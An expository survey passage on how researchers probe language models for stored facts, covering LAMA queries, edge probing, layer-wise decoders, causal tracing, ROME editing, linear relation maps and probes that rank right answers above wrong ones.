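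A learner that has not seen a person's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of guessing it, however many other people's birthdays it has seen. Spelling is different because it has patterns that also apply to new words.

Kalai and colleagues conclude that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. This assumes that the model's probabilities match the training text, as they roughly do before developers train it further as an assistant. A model can avoid these errors by declining to answer.

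Hewitt and Liang's control task has nearly the same structure as a test of arbitrary facts, since it assigns each word a random label that is independent of other words' labels. A probe that passes the task has memorised labels that the researcher supplied, which reveals nothing about the language model. But a language model that completes the sentence about Dante from memory is recalling something from its training text, which is what a factual query is meant to detect.

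Real facts are only partly arbitrary. Zhong and colleagues' classifier, which saw only the words in a subject's name, got 0.3% of the capital-city facts right. It scored 28.6% on relations where many subjects can share an answer, such as place of birth. Capitals are therefore close to arbitrary by Kalai and colleagues' definition, while birthplaces and similar facts follow patterns that a trained prompt can learn.

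Keeping the training and test items separate solves only part of the problem. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, some probes predict statistics for short word sequences, and no sequence occurs in both training and test data. These probes cannot benefit from memorising sequences, but they can use a real regularity, because the test sequences consist of words from the training data. Studies of learned prompts also keep the test facts out of training, but there the researcher needs to exclude the regularities that carry over, such as the link between "football" and FIFA.

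Zhong and colleagues randomised the network instead of the labels because random labels would have destroyed the patterns linking names to answers, and they wanted to measure the effect of those patterns.

### Names, and other cases on the border

Labelling named entities is one of the edge-probing tasks, but the sentence does not always contain enough information to determine the label. For example, "She wrote a book about Disney" does not show whether Disney is a person or a company. A reader has to know who or what the name can refer to, and then guess.

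BERT-large's context-free vectors score 91.8 on this task, and context raises the score only to 96.5. Tenney and colleagues attribute the high starting point to word-level priors, meaning the label a word usually takes. For a name, this prior is partly knowledge of the world. But the probe may also have learned some names from its training labels, and endings such as "Inc." indicate the type, so the 91.8 does not measure only stored facts.

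The vector for a name can also carry more specific facts. Dufter and colleagues tested this with fastText, whose vectors ignore context. For each relation in LAMA, they took all the correct answers as candidates and picked the one whose vector was most similar to the subject's. For "Paris is the capital of ___", the method picks the country whose vector is closest to that of "Paris", without using the words "is the capital of".

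With a vocabulary of a million entries, fastText got 41.2% of the facts in LAMA right. BERT-base got 39.6% with the same candidates and the usual prompts. On LAMA-UHN, which leaves out many facts that are easy to guess from names, fastText scored 33.4% and BERT-base scored 30.7%. With a vocabulary of only 30,000 entries, fastText scored 16.4% on LAMA, because more names have to share fragments instead of having their own vectors.

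The candidate lists help fastText a great deal because they contain only answers of the right type. Still, the result shows that associations between names are enough to match BERT at ranking, though it does not prove that BERT uses the same method. When Dufter and colleagues took vectors for isolated names from BERT's layers and compared them in the same way, they got scores well below those of BERT's ordinary prompts.

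Learned prompts also make the distinction between linguistic probes and factual queries less clear. OptiPrompt trains its prompt vectors on labelled facts, so it needs controls much as a linguistic probe does, although BERT's own output head still supplies the answer. *Probing via Prompting* applies this design to grammar by training a prompt that makes the model output linguistic labels.

Researchers also train classifiers on hidden vectors to predict whether a model will answer a question correctly. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues) compared classifiers trained on the model's own vectors with classifiers trained on another model's vectors for the same questions. On standard tests, the two did about equally well, perhaps because models tend to get the same questions right. The classifiers may therefore be detecting which questions are easy rather than what a particular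 model has stored. This agreement between models would not be a problem for a grammar probe, because both models can get the answer from the same sentence.

### Observational and constructive evidence

Hewitt's blog post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* distinguishes two kinds of evidence about neural networks. In an *observational* study, researchers run the model on the task it was trained for, often with specially written inputs, and check whether it behaves as expected. In a *constructive* study, they propose a family of functions that might recover a property from the model's vectors and use labelled data to find the best one. For the structural probe, the family is all possible matrices $B$.

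An observational study can be done without a theory of how the model produces its behaviour, but it does not reveal the mechanism either. A successful constructive study yields a working method for extracting the property. If the study fails, the property may still be present in a form outside the chosen family.

Edge probing and LAMA differ in both the kind of knowledge they test and the kind of evidence they provide, since edge probes are constructive and LAMA's handwritten fact queries are observational. Minimal pairs help to separate these two differences because they test grammar but are observational, like LAMA's queries. They check whether a model gives the grammatical sentence in a pair a higher probability than the ungrammatical one.

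Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Probing Across Time*, used all three kinds of test on RoBERTa during training. They trained the model for a million steps and tested 62 saved versions of it. They call trained classifiers "structural" and tests of the model's own output "behavioural", so their use of "structural" covers far more than Hewitt and Manning's structural probe.

On the classifier tests, 97% of the improvement came in the first fifth of training. Scores on most tests of facts and common sense took more than half of training to reach 97% of their best value, and they fluctuated more. Scores on most minimal-pair tests improved at least as quickly as the classifier scores. Since grammar appeared early on both the classifier and minimal-pair tests, the early rise in the classifier scores is unlikely to be a side effect of training a classifier.

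In *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?*, Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues instead varied the amount of text, comparing RoBERTa models trained on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million, 1 billion and about 30 billion words. They fitted a curve to the edge-probing scores and estimated that fewer than 20 million words are enough for 90% of the possible improvement. Accuracy on minimal pairs rose most between 1 million and 100 million words, and by only six points after that.

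By contrast, scores on most LAMA tests improved fastest after 100 million words, and many showed no clear sign of levelling off at 30 billion. This may be because grammar recurs in nearly every sentence, while a given person's birthplace appears in only a few.

One edge-probing task, resolving Winograd pronouns, behaved more like the fact queries. The task often requires common sense, and scores rose clearly only between 1 billion and 30 billion words of training text. The dataset is small and its scores are noisy, but the result suggests that how much text a model needs depends more on the knowledge a task requires than on the format of the test.

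### Inferences that fail

A model can score well on linguistic probes without having stored many facts. Zhang and colleagues' models trained on 100 million words were close to their best on most edge-probing tasks, but still had much room to improve on LAMA. A high score on factual queries does not guarantee a high score on linguistic probes either. FastText matched BERT on facts when choosing from a list of candidates, but its context-free vectors cannot represent who did what to whom in a sentence.

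Findings about which layers hold linguistic information do not carry over to facts. Parse trees are easiest to recover from the middle layers of BERT, but this is not evidence that BERT stores or retrieves facts there. A factual query cannot show where this happens, because it measures only the model's final output.

A probe's success does not guarantee that the model will give the right answer. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) trained two linear probes on the same hidden vectors, one to predict the correct option and the other to predict the option the model would choose. The second probe was often more than 90% accurate, so the vectors contained information about the model's upcoming choice as well as the right answer, and the two did not always match.

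The gap between probe and prompt scores also varies with the task, so no standard correction can convert one into the other. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026) compared probes and prompts on analogies. For rhetorical analogies, probing open-source models worked much better than prompting them. For analogies between stories, both methods scored about 0.35 on a ranking measure where 1 is perfect.

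## Facts read from the hidden layers

Researchers look for facts layer by layer to find out at which layer an answer becomes available, and whether a model stores facts that it fails to produce. To do this, they need a decoder that turns a hidden vector into an answer. If they train the decoder on text or labelled facts, some of the answers may come from the decoder rather than from the hidden vector.

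### A decoder for every layer of BERT

BERT's output head works properly only on the last layer, because it was trained on that layer's vectors. Wallat, Singh and Anand (2020), in *BERTnesia*, therefore trained a separate head for each of BERT-base's 12 layers. They froze BERT, masked 15% of the tokens in a Wikipedia sample of about two million tokens, and trained each head to predict the masked tokens from its layer's vectors. They could then run the LAMA queries on every layer.

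On T-REx, the last layer answered 29% of the queries correctly, while 34% were answered correctly by at least one layer. For "Rocky Balboa was born in ___", layer 10 gave the expected answer, "Philadelphia", but the last layer ranked it 26th. Wallat and colleagues conclude that the intermediate layers contain facts that the last layer has lost.

BERT had twelve attempts at each fact, so the 34% includes some lucky guesses, as the scores for several prompts did. Accuracy at single layers, which is safer evidence, rose with depth, most steeply after layer 8. Only 7% of the relations had a higher average at an earlier layer than at the last. Facts therefore become readable later in BERT than parse trees, which are easiest to recover around layer 7. But the decoder has to output a word, which the last layers are also trained to do, and Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that this probably raises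 the last layer's score.

Each head has about 24 million parameters, and Wikipedia states many of the facts in LAMA. A head could hardly memorise those facts from such a small training sample, but it could learn which answers are common. Running the heads on a BERT with random weights would have measured this effect, but the study did not include that control. Zhong and colleagues later used it with prompts.

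Wallat and colleagues also trained new heads for versions of BERT fine-tuned on other tasks. The table shows the percentage of T-REx facts answered correctly.

| Fine-tuning | Last layer | Any layer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 34 |
| Ranking passages by relevance (MS MARCO) | 23 | 29 |
| Restoring hidden words (MS MARCO) | 14 | 21 |
| Restoring hidden words (SQuAD) | 15 | 23 |
| Answering questions (SQuAD 2) | 10 | 19 |
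| Answering questions (SQuAD 1) | 6 | 15 |

All the versions scored about the same up to layer 6, so the losses come from the upper layers. Even with the same text, training on ranking preserved more facts than training on restoring hidden words, although the test requires restoring hidden words. Wallat and colleagues suggest that a model needs to relate concepts to one another to judge whether a passage is relevant. The amount of text made little difference, even though MS MARCO has 8.8 million passages and SQuAD only about 500 articles. *BERTnesia* (Wallat, 2021), the extended version of the study, adds that the choice of training data affects how much a model forgets.

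### How a left-to-right model retrieves a fact

In "Beats Music is owned by", a left-to-right model has to predict "Apple" at the last word, "by", so information about Beats Music must reach that position through attention. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) traced the path of this information in GPT-2 (48 layers) and GPT-J (28 layers), using about 1,200 queries for each model that it answers correctly.

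The first experiment blocked attention from the last position to other words, a few neighbouring layers at a time. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words, which express the relation, lowered it by 35 to 45%, at earlier layers. The last position therefore receives information about the relation before information about the subject.

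By then, the subject's vector has changed considerably. Geva and colleagues applied the output-head readout to the last token of the subject and took the 50 highest-scoring tokens. For "Iron Man", these included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". They then measured what share of the 50 also occur in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. The share was 4% in GPT-2 and 12% in GPT-J for the average of the subject's layer-0 vectors, and it rose to nearly 50% in the upper layers. They call this process *subject enrichment*. In GPT-2, it depends mainly on the early feed-forward networks. Switching off ten layers of these networks cut the share by about 88%, while doing the same to attention cut it by less than 30%.

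This measure counts associations as well as facts. The list for Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, contains "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok".

In the final step, *attribute extraction*, the model picks one answer from this information. Geva and colleagues applied the output head to what attention adds at the last position in each layer of GPT-2. In 68% of the queries, the top token was the model's eventual answer in at least one layer. When they blocked attention to the subject, the share fell to 30%. The answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's own vector, so attention does more than copy the most prominent word. For 30% of the extractions in GPT-2 and 39% in GPT-J, the weights of an attention head link the subject to the answer, so not all facts are stored in the feed-forward networks.

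This study doesn't use a trained decoder, so the answers must come from the models. Geva and colleagues note that the output-head readout is less reliable in early layers, but their blocking experiments don't depend on it. The study can't distinguish stored facts from good guesses. If a model associates the name "Jean" with French, enrichment could add "French" to the vector for Jean Marais even if the model has stored nothing about him.

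### Relations that one linear map can approximate

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, asked how complicated the computation from subject to answer is. Let $F(s)$ be the model's final vector for a prompt such as "Miles Davis plays the ___", as a function of the subject's vector $s$ at an intermediate layer. Near a known subject $s_0$, a linear function can approximate $F$, much as a tangent line approximates a curve:

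$$F(s) \approx F(s_0) + W(s - s_0), \qquad W = \frac{\partial F}{\partial s}\bigg|_{s_0}.$$

They averaged $W$ and the constant term over eight examples of a relation, then multiplied $W$ by a constant (2.25 for GPT-J) because the approximation underestimated changes. They applied the resulting map to new subjects. If the relation is linear, a map computed from eight other musicians should turn the vector for Miles Davis into one that the output head decodes as "trumpet".

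The experiment covered 47 relations and counted only facts that GPT-J answers correctly. For almost half the relations, the linear map gave the same answer as the full model for more than 60% of the subjects. It failed on others, especially where the answers are names of people or companies. GPT-J correctly names the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear method reproduced more than 6% of those answers. A linear probe can therefore miss facts that the model reliably produces. How often a fact occurs in the training text may also matter. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes research in which probes for factual relations worked better when the terms appeared together more often.

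The map can't have learned Miles Davis's instrument from labels, because it comes from the model's own derivatives for other musicians. It could still be biased towards common answers, since its constant term is an average over the examples. But this bias is unlikely to explain most of the results, because the same method did much worse on layer-0 vectors, and so did a linear regression trained on eight examples.

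Hernandez and colleagues also inverted the map to calculate what change in the subject's vector should make GPT-J answer "guitar" instead of "trumpet" for Miles Davis. Such edits were more successful for relations where the map matched the model better (a correlation of 0.84), which is good evidence that the model uses the information the map reads.

The maps can also recover a fact when the model gives a false answer. Hernandez and colleagues wrote prompts that state a falsehood twice, such as "The capital city of England is Oslo", and then begin the sentence again. GPT-J gave the true answer 2% of the time. The map, applied to the last mention of the subject, ranked the true answer first 54% of the time and in the top three 71% of the time. GPT-J answers all these queries correctly without the false statements, so it certainly stores the facts. This case is milder than one in which the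 model never produces the fact under an ordinary prompt.

### Tracing a fact to a layer, and editing it

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used an intervention called *causal tracing* to find the layers that matter most for a fact. It runs the model three times:

1. In the clean run, the model processes a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown ___", and the experimenter saves every hidden vector.
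2. In the corrupted run, random noise added to the subject's layer-0 vectors makes the model lose the answer, "Seattle".
3. In the restored run, the subject is again noisy, but the experimenter puts back one clean vector at a chosen word and layer.

If $P$, $P_*$ and $P_{*,h}$ are the probabilities of the correct answer in the three runs, then

$$\text{total effect} = P - P_*, \qquad \text{indirect effect of } h = P_{*,h} - P_*.$$

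If the probability falls from 0.90 to 0.05 and restoring one vector raises it to 0.45, the total effect is 0.85 and the indirect effect of that vector is 0.40.

In GPT-2 XL, the total effect averaged 18.6 percentage points over 1,000 facts. Vectors just before the prediction had large effects, as expected, but so did middle-layer vectors at the subject's last token. Restoring the layer 15 vector at that token recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only the feed-forward output there recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for only the attention output.

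A restored vector might only identify the subject, leaving later layers to retrieve the fact. Meng and colleagues tested this by holding the later feed-forward networks in their corrupted state. Vectors from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while those from higher layers kept most of it. This suggests that the feed-forward networks in between retrieve the fact, and they proposed that these networks also store it.

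To test the proposal, they developed an editing method called ROME. It treats a matrix $W$ in one feed-forward network as a memory that returns a value $v$ for a key $k$. For a new fact, such as the Space Needle being in Paris, ROME finds a value $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris". It then changes the matrix so that $\hat{W}k_* = v_*$, where $k_*$ is the key for the Space Needle, while disturbing the other stored pairs as little as possible. In a test with 10,000 facts, the edited GPT-2 XL gave the new answer 99.8% of the time.

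The success of the edits seemed to confirm the location. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether it does, fact by fact. For 652 facts that GPT-J answers correctly, they measured the tracing effect at each layer and the success of a ROME edit at the same layer. Success is the share of the possible increase in the new answer's probability that the edit achieves:

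$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}.$$

In GPT-J, the size of the tracing effect at a layer barely predicted how well edits there worked, although edits should work best where the effect is largest if tracing finds where a fact is stored. The correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, where ROME normally edits the model, and close to zero at most layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%.

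ROME scored above 96% on average at every tested layer except the last, so tracing had little variation to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In these tests, the choice of layer left much more of the variation unexplained, yet tracing still explained at most an additional 3.2 percentage points.

Causal tracing can't add a fact, because the answer comes from the model's own vectors and output head. ROME does add one, since it searches for a value vector that produces the answer the researcher wants. A successful edit therefore shows that a layer can store a fact, but not that the model originally stored it there. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and only some happen to do so. They still regard tracing as useful evidence of where a model carries factual information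 while it processes a prompt.

### Detecting wrong answers from hidden vectors

Researchers can also probe for whether a model's answer is right instead of decoding the answer. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) let versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B answer questions freely, marked each answer right or wrong, and trained linear classifiers to predict the mark from a hidden vector.

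How well a probe works depends on which token it reads. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", it works best at "Hartford", not at the end of the sentence. The table gives the AUC for the instruction-tuned models on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would give 0.5.

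| Method | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the answer itself | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Probe on the last generated token | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Probe on the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Best method using output probabilities | 0.75 | 0.79 |

The third row shows that a probe can score 0.76 without checking the answer, because the model hasn't produced one yet. The probe may be detecting how hard the question is, as Ashuach and colleagues' classifiers perhaps did.

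The detectors also transferred poorly. Orgad and colleagues trained them on each of ten datasets and tested them on the others. Most did better than chance, but they rarely beat a method that uses only output probabilities. The main exceptions were pairs of tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. Orgad and colleagues conclude that the models have no single representation of truth that applies to all tasks. Earlier studies may have overstated how well such detectors generalise, because they didn't account for what can be learned from the output alone.

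Choosing between several answers to the same question is a harder test, because the probe cannot use the question's difficulty to tell them apart. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers per question and picked the one that the probe rated highest. This improved accuracy on all three tasks. The gains reached 30 to 40 percentage points for some groups of questions, mainly those where the model usually gave a wrong answer or gave no single answer consistently. Those groups left much more room for improvement than the questions that the model usually answered correctly.

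### Hidden knowledge as a difference in ranking

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, turned this kind of comparison into a definition. They measure knowledge of a fact by how well a scoring method ranks right answers above wrong ones. Let $\Omega$ be the set of all pairs of a right answer $a$ and a plausible wrong answer $\tilde{a}$ to a question $q$. For a scoring method $S$,

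$$K = \frac{1}{|\Omega|} \sum_{(a,\tilde{a}) \in \Omega} \mathbb{1}\big[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde{a})\big].$$

An *external* method may use only the model's output probabilities, while an *internal* method may also use hidden vectors. A model has *hidden knowledge* if an internal method achieves a clearly higher average $K$ than every external one. The definition doesn't require the model to produce the right answer, so a model can count as knowing facts that a LAMA query would miss.

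The study tested three external methods and one internal method. The first external method uses the probability that the model generates the answer, and the second adjusts that probability for the answer's length. The third, P(True), uses the probability that the model calls a proposed answer correct when shown it. The internal method is a linear probe on a hidden vector computed from the question and answer together.

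Their example is "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. These are the scores from Gemma-2-9B:

| Answer | Right? | Generation probability | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
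| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Gemma would output "BMW" about three times out of four, but the probe ranks both right answers first. However, the probe scores every answer below 0.5, so as a classifier with a 0.5 cutoff it would reject even the right ones.

The full test had about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers per question from each of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and added the correct answer if it was missing. The probe beat every external method for all three models and all four relations. On average, its $K$ was 40% higher than that of the best external method, equivalent to a rise from 0.50 to 0.70. The gap was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama. P(True) was always the best external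 method, so asking a model to check an answer reveals some of the knowledge that seems hidden when it generates one.

In the most extreme cases, which made up 7.2% of the questions, none of the 1,000 sampled answers was right and the correct answer had a generation probability below 1%, but the probe still ranked it above every wrong answer. When Gekhman and colleagues used the probe to pick from the sampled answers, accuracy rose from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have been 32.0% if the correct answer had been added to the candidates.

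### Whether the probe could find the answer without the fact

Gekhman and colleagues tried to keep the probe from learning the facts itself. They chose relations with many possible answers, removed test questions from the training data, and made sure that no one in a training question about marriage was the answer to a test question. They also trained the probe mostly on questions that the model answers correctly, pairing each right answer with a wrong one from the same model. This should teach the probe to compare answers instead of detecting whether a question is easy. A linear probe trained on 2,000 such questions is very unlikely to have learned whom the people in the test questions married.

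But the probe could have learned what right answers tend to look like. The right answers in its training data matched the names in Wikidata exactly, while the wrong ones were sampled at a high temperature, which makes a model's output more random and often odder. The correct answers added to the test were also Wikidata names, so a probe that prefers normal-looking names would have an advantage even without any information about the fact. The Volvo question has another shortcut, because both right answers share a word with the question. The external methods had no labelled examples to learn such patterns from, and the comparison doesn't include a classifier that sees only the text of the question and answer.

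*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) tested this kind of baseline. On answers that models had generated themselves, a classifier using ten features of the visible text matched or outperformed probes on hidden vectors. Marking answers as right or wrong with simple rules also created a false signal that persisted in transfer tests. The marking problem applies less to Gekhman and colleagues, who used a language model as the judge and checked 1,080 of its decisions by hand, but the problem of visible text features applies directly. Another 2026 critique, *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?*, has the subtitle "Mostly Not".

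Multiple-choice questions avoid part of the problem because their options are fixed in advance. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* found that probes for the right option were consistently more accurate than the models' own answers to these questions. But the probes also learned from labelled questions, and this training may explain some of their advantage in accuracy.

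*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* also includes a task in which the text of an answer doesn't indicate whether it is correct. An ant moves around a grid, and the model has to judge whether a statement of its final position is true. The wrong positions are the correct end points of other paths, so a classifier that saw only the proposed position scored 0.500, which is chance. On short paths, the probe scored 0.70 and the model's output 0.59, so the hidden vectors contained more information than the output showed. On paths too long for the model to follow, the scores were 0.58 and 0.54.

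The model computes the ant's position from the prompt rather than retrieving a stored fact. A similar test for stored facts could use other people's spouses as the wrong answers to a question about marriage. A probe could then no longer succeed by recognising normal-looking names, although it might still succeed by matching a French name with another French name.
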